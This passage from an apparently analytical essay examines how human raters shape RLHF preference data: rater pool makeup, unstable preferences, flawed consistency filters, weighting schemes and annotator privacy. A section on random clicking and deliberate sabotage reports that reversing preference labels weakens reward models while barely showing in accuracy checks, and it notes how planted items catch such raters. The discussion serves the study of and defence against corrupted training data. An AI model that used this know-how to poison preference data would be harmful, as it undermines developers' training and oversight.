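so the pool clears the joke by about two to one. As a poll of public opinion, that is accurate. As evidence of whether the joke hurts anyone, it gives the best-placed witnesses a twentieth of the say. Coyne therefore separates representation, where a pool mirrors the population, from diversity, where it covers a wide range of experience. Diversity matters more for finding harms, because outsiders may not notice them.

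Giving extra weight to the people most affected is reasonable for the joke but much harder for abortion, because the two sides disagree about who is affected.

If raters' authority comes from being representative, they also need a particular population to represent, and it isn't obvious which one that should be for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries. A random sample of Americans has little claim to decide what Brazilians should hear. A pool on a crowdwork platform isn't a random sample, even if it matches the census on age, sex and race, because its members chose to sign up for paid tasks.

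Experts bring their profession's values as well as its knowledge. A doctor who marks down an answer for not telling the user to see a doctor may be right about the medicine, but is also judging how much risk people should take on their own, and patients have a say in that. A developer can reduce the problem by asking experts narrow questions, such as whether the dose is correct, and letting a wider group choose the better answer.

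### Ratings without preferences

All of this assumes that raters have views to contribute. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check this assumption before considering how to combine ratings.

In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many respondents on many issues, the correlation was close to zero. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

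A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. People judge a treatment differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. They have a reason for each answer, but different wording would have produced a different answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks a developer can run: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and comparing a rater's answers to different items about the same value. None of these checks shows whether raters understand a word differently, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting can both answer consistently.

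The researchers tried the first check on PRISM, the dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and they sorted these cases by hand.

| Classification | Share of the 44 cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 57% | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
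| Constructed preference | 32% | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Error in doing the task | 9% | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 2% | Agreement that a good person can't lead an insurrection | 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases only, so it doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting was also partly based on the type of content, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistency over a greeting or similar small talk was classed as a non-attitude. Raters may have had good reasons for some of the changes, since a reply that suits the start of a conversation can be irritating later on.

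To check how rewording affects ratings, the researchers used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 Prolific workers each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Three pairs of prompts seemed to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

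That person's scores are hard to defend, but the pairs weren't all equivalent. Raters scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second on average, so many of them apparently saw a difference between the two requests. In another pair, only one version included a statement that the user would not exploit the weaknesses they found. Three pairs are also too few to estimate how often wording changes people's ratings.

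*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people remember their choices by asking 50 Prolific participants to choose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report 91% of these switches. One praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

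This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants could no longer see the other response, and some gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen. But people can readily explain a choice they never made, so the written explanations that some buyers ask for don't prove that a rater chose with care.

### What a consistency filter removes

A developer might remove raters who give inconsistent ratings if those ratings carry little information. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this idea on PluriHarms with an "inconsistency ratio". For each rater and each theme, such as child safety, they measured how much the rater's scores varied within the theme and divided this by how much that rater's scores varied within random sets of the same number of prompts. Raters with lower ratios count as more consistent.

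They report that removing the less consistent half of raters changed the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. The simulation drew five raters at a time, as a developer on a budget might. The appendix suggests a smaller effect, since keeping only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Keeping only the less consistent half flipped another 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure apparently adds together the results of two opposite filters. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts.

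A more serious problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Suppose a theme contains three innocent prompts about drugs and three dangerous ones. A careful rater scores the innocent ones 10 and the dangerous ones 90, a variance of 1,600. Another rater objects to the whole subject and gives every prompt 80, a variance of zero. If random sets of each person's scores have an average variance of 1,200, the careful rater's ratio is 1.33 and the other's is 0, so the filter would remove the careful rater and keep the one who scored every prompt the same.

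This may be why the raters who counted as more consistent also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that less consistent raters are too permissive. It could equally mean that the ratio favours people who condemn whole topics. Either way, the filter mostly removes raters on one side of a disagreement about how cautious a chatbot should be.

The filter might also remove some demographic groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that background traits hardly predicted the ratio among 97 raters, and concluded that no simple screening rule would work. But even a difference too small to be useful for screening can affect who remains. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than other raters', and the remaining differences between individuals had a standard deviation of about 0.09. If half the pool were women and the ratios followed a bell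 curve, removing the less consistent half would remove about 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The true difference in ratios could be zero or twice as large, so a developer who uses such a filter should check the demographics of the remaining raters.

Asking people to check their own work is a fairer way to find mistakes. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, explained their labels, and later reviewed their own and one another's. They rejected as errors some labels that had looked like legitimate disagreement. But the 500 items still averaged 1.5 different labels each after annotators reviewed their own work, and 1.28 after peer review. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise found that disagreement came largely from stable differences between annotators rather than random noise.

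Repeating items is cheap too. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would cost $250. For greetings and similar exchanges, they advise asking only whether the reply is acceptable, or leaving those exchanges out.

### Random clicks and sabotage

Some raters don't report their actual preferences. One contractor told Cox about clicking at random and deliberately making bad choices to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too.

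The arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. When 70% of raters prefer the blunt answer, the gap between the two scores is 0.85. If a tenth of the ratings are random clicks, the blunt answer's share falls to 68% and the gap to 0.75. If a tenth instead come from saboteurs who share the others' tastes but click on the answer they like less, the share falls to 66% and the gap to 0.66. One saboteur among 300 equally busy raters would change the gap by less than 0.01. But when 20 people supply most of the ratings, one of them might supply 4%, enough to lower the gap to 0.77 if that person is a saboteur. A saboteur could also have more influence on a rare topic, where theirs might be the only rating.

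Wu tested the effect on real reward models by reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's preference data. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Smaller gaps aren't necessarily harmful, since a developer can compensate by weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model. It is more worrying that the damage was barely visible in the usual check, which is how accurately the model predicts preferences. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

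Repeated items will expose a rater who clicks at random, but not one who consistently picks the worse answer. Items with known answers can catch both.

### Choosing whose votes count

A developer who wants to hear from a small group can use stratified recruitment, which sets a target number of raters for each group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a representative pool of 200 raters would include about ten of its members, too few to separate the group's views from individual quirks. The developer could instead recruit 50 of the 200 raters from the group, then give each of them a weight of 0.2 and everyone else about 1.27, which restores the group's share to 5%. It could also deliberately give the group more or less influence by choosing other weights. But the law may rule out recruiting to such targets, as it did when OpenAI hired its contractors.

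A developer can weight raters' labels after collecting them only if it keeps each rater's labels separate. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) urges researchers to release them that way, at least for part of a dataset, with a code for each annotator. Anyone using the dataset can then still compute a majority vote, from which the individual labels could not be recovered. Keeping individual labels can also produce a better model, as it did when Ali and colleagues trained models to be less toxic.

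*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a large dataset would rate any comment for toxicity. The user then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, or more people from the group that a comment attacks. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and combines them. It repeats this 100 times so that the verdict doesn't depend on which individuals were drawn.

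The researchers asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of those juries. The original annotators were 74% White, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed more than usual.

It is unclear how much of that 14% came from the new juries. The jury model also predicted ratings better than the standard classifier when the mix of annotators stayed the same, so better predictions probably changed some verdicts. The form may also have influenced the moderators' choices, since people who see seven racial categories and 12 seats may be inclined to fill every category.

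The system predicts each juror's response to a comment from their other ratings, without any juror reading it. For some combinations of traits, the dataset didn't contain enough people to fill a jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could also pick a racist jury. The method shows who was chosen to vote but doesn't ensure that the choice is fair. Coyne counts it as an example of authority, but the jurors have little authority if the developer can replace them whenever it dislikes the verdict.

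Other methods try to distinguish disagreement between groups from careless annotation. Xu and Jurgens describe NUTMEG, which estimates how reliable each annotator is while allowing different groups to have different correct answers. An annotator who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group needn't count as unreliable.

### Documentation and its price

Outsiders can't judge whether a pool of raters suits its purpose without knowing who was in it. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and similar material in *Web(er) of Hate* and found that 78 (58%) gave no demographic information about annotators. Age and gender were the most commonly reported traits, in 33 datasets each. Only three datasets reported political leanings, although annotators' beliefs predict their ratings of offensive posts better than most demographic traits do. At least 48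 datasets settled disagreements by majority vote, and nine discarded the items on which annotators disagreed.

Missing demographic information matters less when annotators are applying a researcher's detailed definition of hate speech, because their own views aren't supposed to count. In that case, readers need the instructions and the results of any screening test. When the labels are meant to show what the public finds hateful, readers need to know which part of the public the annotators come from. Even a full demographic table has limits, since Maurer and colleagues conclude that much of the variation in labels comes from individuals' reactions to particular items.

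More detailed records reveal more about the annotators' lives. Li and colleagues collected ten demographic facts and 21 psychological measures from each person, including income, religion, politics, moral values and empathy. Five age bands, five racial categories, four levels of education and three political leanings make 300 combinations, so in a pool of 100 people, many would have a combination that no one else shared. A colleague who knew that someone had taken part might then find that person's row in the data and read their opinion of every prompt.

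The risk is greater for contractors than for volunteers in a one-off study. The vendor knows the contractors' names and decides whether they get more work, so a question about religion or sexuality is hard to refuse, and an honest answer could lose them future assignments.

A developer can protect raters' privacy and still publish useful information about them. An independent researcher could hold the personal details, keep them from the people who assign work, and release only totals for groups above a minimum size. Answering should be voluntary, but many raters may then decline, as about half of InstructGPT's contractors did when OpenAI surveyed them.
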